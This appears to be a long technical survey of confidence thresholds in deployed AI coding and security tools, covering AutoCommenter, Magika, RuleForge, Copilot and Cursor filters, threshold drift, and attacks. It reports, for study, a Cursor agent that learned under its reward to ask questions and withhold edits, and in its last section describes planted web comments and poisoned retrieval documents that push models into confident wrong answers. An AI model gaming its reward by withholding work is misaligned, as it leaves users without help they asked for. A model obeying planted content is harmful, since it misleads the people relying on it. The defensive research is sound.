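AutoCommenter, another Google tool, generates the review comments themselves. It checks code in four languages against the company's coding rules and links each comment to the rule the code breaks. In the Go language, a function's description usually begins with the function's name, and *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of one that doesn't. The model outputs the position of the problem, the address of the rule and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study doesn't explain how the model calculates the score.

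About 3,000 volunteers began using the tool in July 2022. The team started with a threshold of 0.98 to avoid losing the volunteers' trust. After reading several hundred results, the team found that about 80% of the comments it suppressed were right. Suppressing such comments makes sense only if a wrong comment does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. This may be true in a tool's first weeks, when a few bad comments can put people off, but it is harder to defend later.

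The labelled data consisted of comments by human reviewers, who don't point out every violation. They may mention a repeated mistake only once, leave out the link to the rule, or concentrate on other parts of the code. If the model found a violation that the reviewer didn't mention, the evaluation counted it as an error, which made the model look less precise than it was.

The team first tried a separate threshold for each language, because Python's scores had a different distribution from the others. This had worked for suggested edits but failed here. Each language has many rules, and the model gave some of them higher scores than others whether or not its comments were correct. A single threshold for all of Python therefore favoured the same few rules and suppressed many correct comments about the rest. The team solved this by calculating a threshold for each rule from labelled reviews.

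AutoCommenter has posted comments about 330 rules, but 85 of them account for 90% of the comments. The thresholds for some of the other 245 rules may therefore rest on very few examples. Vijayvergiya and colleagues don't say how they handled rare rules or what precision they required.

The number of comments AutoCommenter posted also depended on which lines it could comment on and how the model generated its output. In a test on past reviews with the new thresholds, it found violations in 6% of changed files, but 80% of its comments concerned lines the developer hadn't touched. Removing those left comments in 1.3% of files. The team then had the model consider four candidate outputs instead of building one from the most likely token at each step. This raised the figure to 3.9% and made the comments more varied, with the ten most common rules accounting for 41% of them instead of 80%. Considering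 four candidates took about two seconds, too slow for comments that appear while someone is typing, so the code editor kept the simpler method.

### Right comments that nobody wanted

AutoCommenter's main measure of success was the useful ratio, the share of rated comments that received a thumbs-up or a request from the reviewer to fix the problem. After several months the ratio had levelled off at 54%, below the 80% the team wanted before a wider release.

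In April 2023, 15 developers from other teams assessed about 370 comments without seeing the original ratings. They considered 60% useful. Many of the rest had recurring problems. Some were wrong, such as advice to use one C++ function where another was needed. Others were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. A few linked to long pages with several guidelines, so the author couldn't tell which one applied.

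The team stopped the tool from citing 17 rules. Without them, the useful ratio for past comments would have been 66% according to the original users and 74% according to the 15 raters. By these figures, the rules accounted for at least 18% of the rated comments. The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the team measured it on the same comments it used to choose the rules. The team then removed five similar rules and rewrote the summaries for all the frequently cited ones. The ratio in actual use reached the 80% target and later exceeded it.

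Suppressing 22 rules has the same effect as giving them a threshold that no comment can pass. A stricter confidence threshold might have reduced the wrong C++ advice, but it couldn't have solved the missing full stop problem, because the model could be confident and right. The score estimated whether a reviewer would cite the rule, while the useful ratio also depended on whether the author cared.

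The model's confidence score also couldn't show that a rule had changed. Soon after the first release, users reported many comments based on an old guideline for Python imports. Google had revised the guideline in early 2022, but the model had learned the old version from earlier reviews. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team blocked the affected comments with text filters.

In July 2023, Google gave AutoCommenter to a randomly chosen half of its developers and compared them with the other half. There was no statistically significant change in the total length of reviews, the time people actively spent on them or the number of rounds between author and reviewer. Coding speed improved slightly, perhaps because developers had to look up fewer rules. The team concluded that the tool did no harm and released it to everyone in October. The team published no effect sizes or margins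 of error, so the results don't rule out a small saving or loss of review time.

### Magika: a threshold for every file type

Magika, Google's file-type detector, applies the same method to a classifier. It reads a small part of a file's content and assigns a probability to each type on a fixed list. Gmail uses the result to choose which security scanner examines an attachment. Like PYInfer, Magika chooses a single label, which avoids the problems of length and wording.

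In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe the first version of the tool, which recognised 113 file types. They found that a probability of 0.80 was enough to identify HTML, but the same threshold gave poor accuracy for PDF files. They therefore set a separate threshold for each type, choosing the value that kept the most correct answers at 99% precision. They had about 10,000 validation files for almost every type, much more evidence than was available for AutoCommenter's rarer rules.

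If no type passes the threshold, Magika outputs TXT or UNKNOWN. TXT is less specific but usually still true, since an HTML page is a kind of text, whereas UNKNOWN is a placeholder. Files below about 100 bytes often get one of these labels because they contain too little evidence. An older tool, guesslang, had no such fallback and labeled even random text as a programming language. The code editor VS Code used guesslang, and its developers had to add their own rules to make it more cautious.

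The 99% applies to a test collection with roughly equal numbers of each file type, which few real collections resemble. Suppose Magika labels 10,000 files of one type correctly and wrongly gives the same label to 101 others, for a precision of 99%. If that type is 100 times rarer in a company's files and the rest of the mix stays the same, Magika will give 100 right labels for every 101 wrong ones, and precision will fall to about 50%. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures don't transfer directly to other collections, and they advise users with unusual files to adjust the tool.

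Magika has changed considerably since that study. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced the first stable version in November 2025, with support for more than 200 file types and a new engine written in Rust. piwheels' *magika* lists 1.0.3, from May 2026, as the newest stable Python version. A trial version of 2.0 followed on November 19, according to pepy.tech's *magika*, but 0.6.3 still made up 70% of downloads over the preceding quarter.

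Google's *Magika* still has a threshold for each type and three settings for how much error a user will tolerate. The project page describes them, and the source code (Google, 2024) shows what they do.

- High-confidence, the default, applies the separate threshold for each type.
- Medium-confidence applies one general threshold to all types.
- Best-guess always returns the most likely type, whatever its score.

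The code differs slightly from the published method because it considers only the most likely type. Suppose that type has a probability of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.90, while the second most likely has a probability of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.40. The published method would select the second type, the only one that passes its threshold, but the code returns a generic label.

When the score is too low, the code keeps the model's original guess next to the generic label and records low confidence as the reason for the change, so users can check which guess was replaced. The Amazon team made the same distinction with its REJECTED label. To choose between TXT and UNKNOWN, the code assumes that the model was at least right about whether the file contains text.

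If a file is too small for the model, the tool uses a simple check of the characters to choose between the two labels. It gives the result a score of 1.0, the same score that defaults get in Kizito's language Turn.

The best setting depends on what happens to files with a generic label. If a mail system sends every UNKNOWN file to a thorough scanner, a strict threshold mainly adds computing time. If the system skips specialised scanning for those files, the same threshold could let a dangerous file through, and using the model's best guess may be safer.

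### RuleForge: a second judgement in place of likelihood

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a threshold to decide which security rules are worth testing further. Its RuleForge system turns descriptions of newly disclosed software flaws into rules that detect web requests meant to exploit them. One rule flags requests to a particular page of a Jira add-on if they contain "../../", which attackers use to reach private files. A rule that is too broad would mark ordinary users as attackers.

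*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) generates five candidate rules for each flaw and tests them on ten artificial requests. A rule must classify at least eight correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reads the rule and the description of the flaw, and estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests and the probability that it targets something that merely tends to accompany the attack. Subtracting these from 1 gives the rule's sensitivity and specificity scores, which must be at least 0.5 and 0.7 respectively.

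Likelihood would only measure how predictable the rule's text was to the model that wrote it, and a predictable rule can still be far too broad. The judge evaluates the finished rule against its purpose and outputs a number, much as the second model in CONSTRUCT rates extracted fields. Asking the judge about possible faults worked better than asking whether the rule was right, and specific questions about false alarms worked better than general ones.

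Asking the model to rate its confidence in each rule as it wrote the rule didn't help. The ratings were always between 0.7 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted every rule. Garg and colleagues didn't test token likelihood, so their results don't show whether it would have done better or worse than the judge.

On 100 rules, the product of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.75 and a calibration error of 0.17. It ranked rules about as well as likelihood ranked product attributes at Amazon. But the system applies a separate threshold to each score, so its decisions can differ from the product's ranking. A rule with scores of 0.5 and 0.7 (product 0.35) passes, while one with scores of 0.95 and 0.65 (product 0.62) fails. The stricter threshold for specificity fits the team's priority of avoiding false alarms, but the study doesn't explain how the team chose either threshold.

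RuleForge's first fallback is to give the judge's reasons to the generating model, which can revise each rule up to five times. One such reason was that a pattern would match any query containing a single quotation mark, including a search for "O'Brien". The generating model can use that explanation, which a likelihood score alone could not have provided, to revise the rule.

The team tested the system by generating rules for 50 flaws with and without the judge. Both runs produced the same number of good rules, but the judge reduced false positives by 67% and rules that matched no traffic by 71%. The study gives no absolute counts, and with 50 flaws they may be small. For example, reductions from six to two and from seven to two would produce the same percentages. The run with the judge also gave the generating model more detailed feedback, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of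 the thresholds from the effect of the feedback.

A rule with a passing score must clear further checks before it goes into production. If the rule doesn't inspect the body of a request, the system searches a large sample of real traffic and requires that more than 70% of the matching IP addresses have a bad reputation. A security engineer then reviews every remaining rule. The judge's threshold mainly reduces the work of these later checks, so it can be less strict than if it were the only check.

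### Finding out about withheld values

The four teams used different evidence to find out whether their thresholds withheld too much.

| Tool | Evidence about withheld values | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Google's suggested edits | Edits of every score for past reviews, then trials with lower targets | Good edits that differ from the author's |
| AutoCommenter | Several hundred results read by hand | Violations for which the model generated no comment |
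| Magika | Test files with known types | Errors from a different mix of files |
| RuleForge | Traffic checks on 100 rules of varying scores | Rules that inspect the body of a request |

User ratings can't replace this evidence because users can rate only what the tool shows them. A tool could have a useful ratio of 80% and still withhold thousands of good comments that scored below the threshold. Developers also rated only about 10% of the comments AutoCommenter showed in the review system and 2% of those in the code editor.

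Whether users notice the withholding depends on the fallback. A developer can see when a reviewer's comment has no suggested edit, which may be how early users knew that the tool was too cautious. When AutoCommenter withholds a comment, the code looks the same as code without any violations, so users won't report the missing comment and the team has to look for it.

With little effort, a team can estimate how often withheld values are right by checking a random sample of them. If it checks 300 and finds 80% right, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. But an average for everything below the 0.98 threshold doesn't show where the new threshold should be. Values between 0.90 and 0.98 might be right 95% of the time, and values below 0.50 only 40% of the time. The team should sample each range of scores separately. If the same score corresponds to different accuracy for different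 rules or languages, it should also sample each important category separately.

Sampling shows whether the withheld values were right, but measuring what would have happened if people had seen them requires a comparison group. Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimate that developers resolved about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments. The comment no longer applied to the final code in half of 6,000 cases, and the code's author had fixed the problem in 80% of 40 such cases checked by hand. The small size of the manual check alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 46%. More importantly, some authors would have fixed the problem anyway, because they noticed it themselves or a colleague mentioned it. To measure this, Google could run AutoCommenter on a control group's code without showing the comments, and count how many violations disappear. If 25% did, the tool would be responsible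 for only 15 percentage points of the 40%.

The same uncertainty affects the 7.5% of comments that developers resolved with a suggested edit. That figure doesn't measure how long the author would have needed without the edit, or how much time other people spent reading bad suggestions. Frömmgen and Kharatyan announced a 12-week controlled experiment on productivity, but Frömmgen and colleagues report acceptance rates and don't compare working time. Their forecast of hundreds of thousands of hours saved each year therefore remains an estimate. Early users can also be unrepresentative. Acceptance of the second version reached 9.4% during its trial and settled at about 7.5% once everyone had it.

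Developers liked most of the AutoCommenter comments they rated, but review times didn't change measurably in an experiment that compared having the tool with not having it. This shows why such a comparison matters, but the experiment didn't compare different thresholds. To find the best threshold, a team would have to give randomly chosen groups different thresholds and keep everything else the same, including the layout, speed and filters.

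## Deployed tools that predict whether the user will accept

AutoCommenter's comments about missing full stops were correct, but users didn't want them. A tool can avoid such cases by predicting whether the user will accept a suggestion. Makers of code editors have the data for this because their software records every response. While a programmer types, the editor shows a possible continuation in grey, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab or reject by continuing to type.

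These tools use the predicted chance of acceptance as the confidence score. The prediction can draw on facts unrelated to the suggestion's likelihood, such as how fast the programmer is typing. It can also underestimate or overestimate a suggestion's quality, because a programmer may reject a correct line while typing too fast to read it, or accept a line with a bug that only appears in testing. Some rejected suggestions are still useful, for instance when one gets a function's arguments wrong but reminds the programmer of its name.

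### Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot was one of the first widely used tools to predict whether the user would accept a suggestion. In 2022, a programmer who took apart its editor extension found a small filter that makes this prediction. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the filter as a logistic regression on 11 features that hides the suggestion when the score is below 15%.

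*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the features and their weights. The features include the programming language, the time since the last decision, the position in the file and the last character before the cursor. A digit before the cursor lowers the score, presumably because numbers are hard to guess. None of the features describes the suggestion. The extension calculated the score before it contacted the language model, so a low score also saved the computation needed to generate a suggestion.

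A logistic regression adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The outcome of the previous suggestion had one of the largest weights, 0.997. Adding 0.997 to the sum multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises a score of 0.10 to 0.23. At the same position in the same file, a user could therefore get a suggestion after accepting the previous one but not after rejecting it.

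GitHub never published what it trained the filter to predict. Jackson and colleagues guess that it predicted the chance of acceptance. If so, a 15% threshold makes sense when the benefit of an accepted suggestion is about 5.7 times the harm of a rejected one. This calculation doesn't apply if the filter predicted something else.

GitHub (2023) reported that a small model in the editor had reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%, using information such as how the user responded to the last suggestion. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* reports that a later filter raised the acceptance rate by 6% in relative terms. Neither announcement explains how the company measured the change.

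### What the logs of 535 programmers show

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied how such a filter should work. They started from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{V + L}{W - R},$$

where $V$ is the time needed to check the suggestion, $L$ the time spent waiting for it, $W$ the time needed to write the code after rejecting it, and $R$ the time needed to correct it after accepting it. This is Chow's rule with the costs in seconds. If checking takes 3 seconds, writing 20 and correcting 5, with no waiting, the threshold is 3/15, or 0.20. For a short line that takes 2 seconds to check and saves only 4, it is 0.50.

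The threshold should therefore differ between suggestions, but these times are hard to predict. The best model for checking time explained only 13% of the variation. Mozannar and colleagues settled for fixed thresholds on the chance of acceptance.

The data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 168,000 Copilot suggestions in Python over two weeks and accepted roughly a fifth of them. The filter has two stages. The first uses only the code and the programmer's recent actions, and can block a suggestion before Copilot generates it. If the first stage's prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates a suggestion and a second model determines whether to show it. The second model's inputs include the suggestion's length, its content and Copilot's confidence in it, so likelihood is one feature among many. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a model without the suggestion as input.

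The table shows two settings, tested on logs the team kept out of training. The last two rows follow from the published figures and the test logs' 22.5% acceptance rate.

| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 25.3% | 52.9% |
| Hidden suggestions that users had rejected | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Suggestions not generated at all | 12.9% | 0% |
| Accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |
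| Acceptance rate of the rest | 28% | 38% |

Mozannar and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 45.6% for the aggressive setting, but their formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that the filter would hide. The cautious setting looks attractive, but the aggressive one would hide a fifth of the suggestions that programmers had accepted.

Both columns assume that people would have behaved the same way with the filter on. The logs can't be used to check this, because they record only how people responded when all of these suggestions were shown. With a quarter of them gone, programmers might read the rest more carefully, or stop pausing to wait for one. They would also write by hand some code that they had accepted from Copilot, so its later suggestions would be different. The filter's inputs would change too, because they include the programmer's last five actions.

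The logs also omit what the programmer was doing. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion, choosing from 12 options. Adding this label raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%, so acceptance evidently depends heavily on information that is in neither the code nor the log.

### Filters in live use

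Some live tests have given results that would not have been expected from logged data. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi retrained a Copilot-style filter on data from their own editor plugin. On past data, it let through 66% of the automatic suggestions that users had accepted and blocked 65% of those they had rejected. They then tested it with 34 developers for two weeks, alongside other filters and a version with no filter. Users accepted 0.62% of suggestions with the Copilot-style filter and 1.42% with no filter. The best filter, which also used the surrounding code, withheld about a third of the requests and reached 1.44%, about the same rate as withholding a third at random would have given.

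One likely reason is that the live version could make suggestions anywhere in the code, while most of the training data came from a fixed set of trigger points, such as after a full stop. Acceptance rates were also low, so each figure is based on few acceptances. The result is more a reason for caution about tests on past data than a measure of how well Copilot's own filter works.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at JetBrains, which makes code editors, on how users adapt to filtering. It compared about 1,700 Kotlin programmers who had an extra filter before generation with a similar number who didn't. The filter was set to block about 20% of requests, but the number of generated suggestions per user fell by only 13.8%, so users with the filter must have created about 8% more opportunities for suggestions.

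The JetBrains team also tested a filter that examines finished suggestions. Across three languages, acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. The share fell in every language, but none of the falls was statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group. In the larger test of the other filter, the share fell by 2.4%, which was statistically significant. Users probably lose some useful suggestions in exchange for fewer bad ones, although an earlier account by JetBrains (2025) describes the share as steady.

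Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that relies mostly on how often a developer has recently accepted suggestions, along with other editor activity such as typing speed and use of commands. Once switched on, the filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Filtering alone can't explain the whole rise, because the rate would have reached only 28.4% even if every blocked request would have led to a rejected suggestion. Something else must have changed, such as how the nine regular users worked or how closely they read the remaining suggestions.

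A filter can also bias its own training data, because users can't accept suggestions they never see. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones, which makes the product noticeably worse for the affected users. Exempting a small random share of suggestions from the filter would provide the same information with less disruption.

The problem is worse when the filter relies on a user's history. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and predicted acceptance with 97% accuracy. The most useful features were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance ratio. Neither measures whether a particular line of code is correct. If a developer rejects many suggestions during one unusual project, such a filter might show them fewer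 good ones in the next, leaving them fewer chances to improve their ratio.

### Cursor: training the model to stay silent

Cursor's engineers considered a separate filter like Copilot's, but in 2025 they described a way to train the suggestion model itself to stay silent. The model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

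$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward from showing a suggestion is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the average reward is 0.15, so showing the suggestion is better than staying silent. At 10%, the average is −0.15. Under these rewards, an accepted suggestion does three times as much good as a rejected one does harm. Rewards of 0.60 for acceptance and −0.40 for rejection would set the threshold at 0.40.

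The model is trained with policy gradient, which lets it vary its behaviour and makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable. The model may come to estimate the chance of acceptance internally, but nobody has to read out that estimate, and no code compares a score with 0.25. The method needs user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the next round of data within about two hours. It can do this because the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. The reward used in practice is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

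The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and colleagues report no control for other changes between the two versions, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. GitHub has published similar figures for a Copilot feature that suggests the next edit anywhere in a file. It ran experiments comparing each of its three 2025 releases with the version then in use, with both running at the same time. The last column multiplies the two changes, assuming both versions had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion.

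| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release gave users many more suggestions that they wanted. Cursor's new model and the May release mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected. This saves users reading time, but a 28% higher acceptance rate does not mean 28% more help. The November release appears to have interrupted users less but lost a few suggestions they would have accepted. Users disagree about whether this is worthwhile, and GitHub has had requests for both fewer and more suggestions.

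Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if the team hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward. A question is a good fallback when a request is ambiguous, but it takes the user's time, and a reward that ignores this encourages the model to withhold edits needlessly.

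### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, predicts user behaviour to filter code review comments. One language model writes the comments, and a much smaller one, a fine-tuned ModernBERT, scores each between 0 and 1. The tool posts only comments that score above a threshold, which the company chose by testing different values on users. Atlassian doesn't say what the threshold is.

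The training label is whether the author changed the commented line afterwards. Atlassian uses the term "resolution rate" for the share of comments followed by such a change. The rate was about 40% while the tool ran on a limited number of code repositories, and fell to about 33% when Atlassian extended the tool to all its internal repositories. Atlassian then retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from the wider group, up from 10,000, and the rate returned to about 40%. The rate for human reviewers' comments is about 45%.

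The fall shows the risk of drawing the calibration sample from only some of a tool's users. The recovery supports Atlassian's explanation that the first ranker's training data covered too narrow a range of code, although the company doesn't describe a comparison group that kept the old ranker. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the comment writer, the resolution rate stayed about the same without retraining, so for this ranker a change of users mattered more than a change of model.

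The ranker's only input is the comment's text. It can learn that developers act on warnings about missing checks more often than on remarks about style, but it can't detect whether a check is missing. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of developers' replies to AI reviewers, describes a case where an agent warned about a possible input problem and the developer replied that the code handled it four lines above. A ranker given only the comment would score this warning the same whether or not those lines existed. Atlassian plans to add the code changes as an input.

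The label can also be wrong. If an author changes a line for an unrelated reason, that counts as a success, and if the author fixes the problem elsewhere in the file, that counts as a failure. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that a closed discussion or a comment displaced by later edits does not prove that anyone corrected the problem. It proposes following each concern through later versions of the code, including partial repairs and problems that come back.

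Atlassian also reports that the reviewer sped up development cycles by 30.8% and reduced human-written review comments by 35.6% in a year-long evaluation across more than 1,900 repositories. These figures are for the whole tool, so they don't show how much the ranker contributed. Fewer human comments could mean that the tool had already found the problems, or that human reviewers were looking less closely.

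### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose a function needs five more lines, the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, and the programmer accepts only correct code. A one-line suggestion has a 90% chance of acceptance and supplies 0.9 accepted lines on average, while a five-line suggestion has only a 59% chance but supplies 2.95.

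Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in an experiment with 164 Python problems. They took a correct solution to each problem, cut it off at every possible point and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose among the pieces. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the model selected a piece from the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it selected a single token. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may themselves have been short, so the size of the bias could differ in other tools.

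GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Counting characters can favor suggestions that are too long, because longer suggestions contain more characters. An early version of GitHub's training reward produced overlong completions full of unnecessary comments, so the team added a penalty for them. JetBrains accounts for later edits by giving an accepted suggestion less weight in training the more the user changes it.

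Code that stays in the file can still be wrong, and a bug that nobody notices counts as a success under all these measures. Acceptance is also a better guide to how productive programmers feel than to how much they get done. The JetBrains team cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but had actually taken about 20% longer. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. But a filter trained on what those developers accepted would have had no data on the lost time.

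## Tests under attack and changed conditions

A well-chosen threshold can later stop working. The shop chose its threshold of 0.9 using one mix of products, scored by one model with one prompt, so the guarantee holds only while future cases resemble that sample.

### How a threshold goes out of date

The error rate can rise even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, 5% of the published weights were for garden furniture, where the error rate was 10%, compared with 0.5% for other products. If that share grows to 26% in spring, the overall error rate rises from about 1% to 3%.

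A new model, a reworded prompt or poorer inputs can also change how often values with a given score are right. Generated weights that used to score 0.85 may now score 0.95 without being right any more often, and a threshold of 0.9 would then accept them all.

*SCOPE* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two answers is better, tested thresholds on new data. Thresholds set for a 10% error rate on an easy collection of comparisons gave error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds set on harder collections and applied to easier ones gave error rates of only 3.5% to 6.7%, so the system withheld judgements it could have given. Thresholds moved safely between collections of similar difficulty. When Goren and colleagues chose thresholds on questions from 38 subject areas and applied them to biographies, the error rate also stayed broadly in line with the target.

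A change in the mix of cases can harm one group more than the average shows. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrated a single threshold on multiple-choice questions and then changed the proportions of the question groups. The error rate within groups exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each subject and difficulty level eliminated these violations for two of three models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the same two models either refused every question or still missed the target slightly. When a new prompt made the thresholds unreliable, recalibrating with that prompt restored the guarantee.

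A score that still ranks answers well may need a new threshold. *SIEVES* (2026) uses a small model to score answers to questions about images. The paper chose a threshold using 3,695 answers from one model and applied it unchanged to answers from OpenAI's o3 on five other data sets. The scores remained useful in many settings, but the paper concluded that the results did not establish control of the error rate.

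Ranking predictions by confidence can fail when inputs are badly degraded. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy. The improvement shrank to zero as the researchers degraded the images, and for the most overconfident models, withholding predictions slightly reduced accuracy.

### Models that change without notice

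The shop may not know that its model has changed, because a hosting company can switch to a compressed version to save money, or alter the hidden instructions, without changing the model's name. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten hosting companies in about 31 model-years of monitoring, or slightly more than one per model per year.

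Their test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log-probabilities of the candidate tokens with earlier averages. It uses averages because log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, depending on what else the provider's computers are processing. (For the same reason, a weight that scores 0.901 on one request might score 0.899 on the next and be left blank.) In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A detected change is a good reason to run the calibration sample again, though it doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong.

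### Three checks on a threshold in use

The easiest check is to track the share of cases withheld, because this needs no labels. If the shop processes 1,000 products a day and normally withholds 30% of the weights, chance moves the daily share by about 3 percentage points in either direction. A jump to 40% would be obvious within a day. The shop should also track the share for each supplier, since a problem with one small supplier would barely affect the total.

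This check misses errors the model makes with high confidence. In the garden furniture example, the share of weights withheld might stay the same while the error rate triples. The shop therefore also has to audit a random sample of the weights it publishes.

Suppose an audit checks 300 weights. The expected number of errors is three if the error rate is 1% and nine if the rate has risen to 3%. An alarm set at nine errors would miss the increase in 45% of audits. Setting it at seven detects the increase 80% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of audits at the normal rate. A second audit of 300 new weights raises the chance of detection to 96%.

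How soon the shop notices depends on how many weights it can check per day. If a shop publishes 1,000 weights a day and checks 10, the first audit takes a month, and the shop would publish about 900 wrong weights in that time instead of 300. If it checks 50 a day, the audit takes six days and about 180 wrong weights go out.

The shop can detect a large change without completing a full audit. If it also raises the alarm whenever a group of 50 contains at least four errors, the false alarm rate per audit rises by at most about one percentage point. An error rate of 10% would trigger this alarm in three out of four groups.

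The third check is a random audit of withheld weights, like the one the AutoCommenter team used to find out how many good comments it was suppressing. If about 60 in 100 withheld weights are normally right and 90 are right in a new sample of 100, the scores have probably become too low. A sample of that size is large enough to detect such a change. Checking only the published weights would not reveal it, because they might all still be right.

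### Wrong values pushed above the threshold

An attacker can try to defeat a threshold by changing the inputs. This can make wrong values score high enough for the system to emit them, or make right values score so low that the system withholds them and stops being useful.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, demonstrated the first harm on four models that return a choice and its probability without writing out their reasoning. The models had to click the right button on 1,440 simulated web pages, for example to say which of two numbers was larger. The researchers then added a visitor's comment containing a false claim but left the numbers unchanged. The table shows the results when the comment stated a wrong answer.

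| Model | Accuracy, clean page | Mean confidence, clean page | Accuracy, false answer on page | Mean confidence, false answer on page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% | 93.0% | 36.8% | 83.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% | 95.4% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% | 76.6% | 33.8% | 79.4% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% | 90.4% | 43.0% | 89.3% |

The scores were well calibrated on clean pages, with an average calibration error of 2.6%, but the false answers raised the error to 36.7%. Jev 1.14 resisted the false answers fairly well, but its accuracy fell to 27% when the comment misrepresented what the numbers meant.

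Jev 1.13 changed 838 right answers to wrong ones when it was shown a false answer, and 631 of the wrong ones scored 0.8 or higher. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have stopped about a quarter of these errors. Raising the threshold could even increase the error rate among the answers that still passed.

A little reasoning helped much more. On 48 of the tasks, Luna Decisions got 39% of the manipulated pages right, even with a prompt that advised caution. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same underlying model but wrote an average of fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, got 96% right. The average response time rose from 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. The advice to be cautious was less reliable on its own. It made false answers less effective against all four models but made misrepresented numbers more effective against three.

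Planted documents have a similar effect on models that answer from search results. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave its tokens a higher average probability when two of the five retrieved documents were false. Ten repeated answers also agreed more closely, so a score based on agreement would fail in the same way as likelihood. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 presented wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading documents grew. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers can also distort the confidence a model states in its answer.

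A separate model that checks the answer against its source can be even more misleading. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a verifier on questions about building rules. Without a filter on the retrieved documents, the verifier's average confidence was 0.74 for wrong answers that cited a planted passage and 0.64 for right answers. Its AUROC was 0.21, far worse than guessing. The verifier worked as designed, because the planted passages did support the wrong answers.

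Ren and colleagues instead propose a detector that checks whether the model's attention is concentrated on one or two documents. It separated manipulated from clean cases with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three question sets. The detector requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one type of planted document. An attacker might avoid this concentration of attention by spreading the false claim across all five documents.

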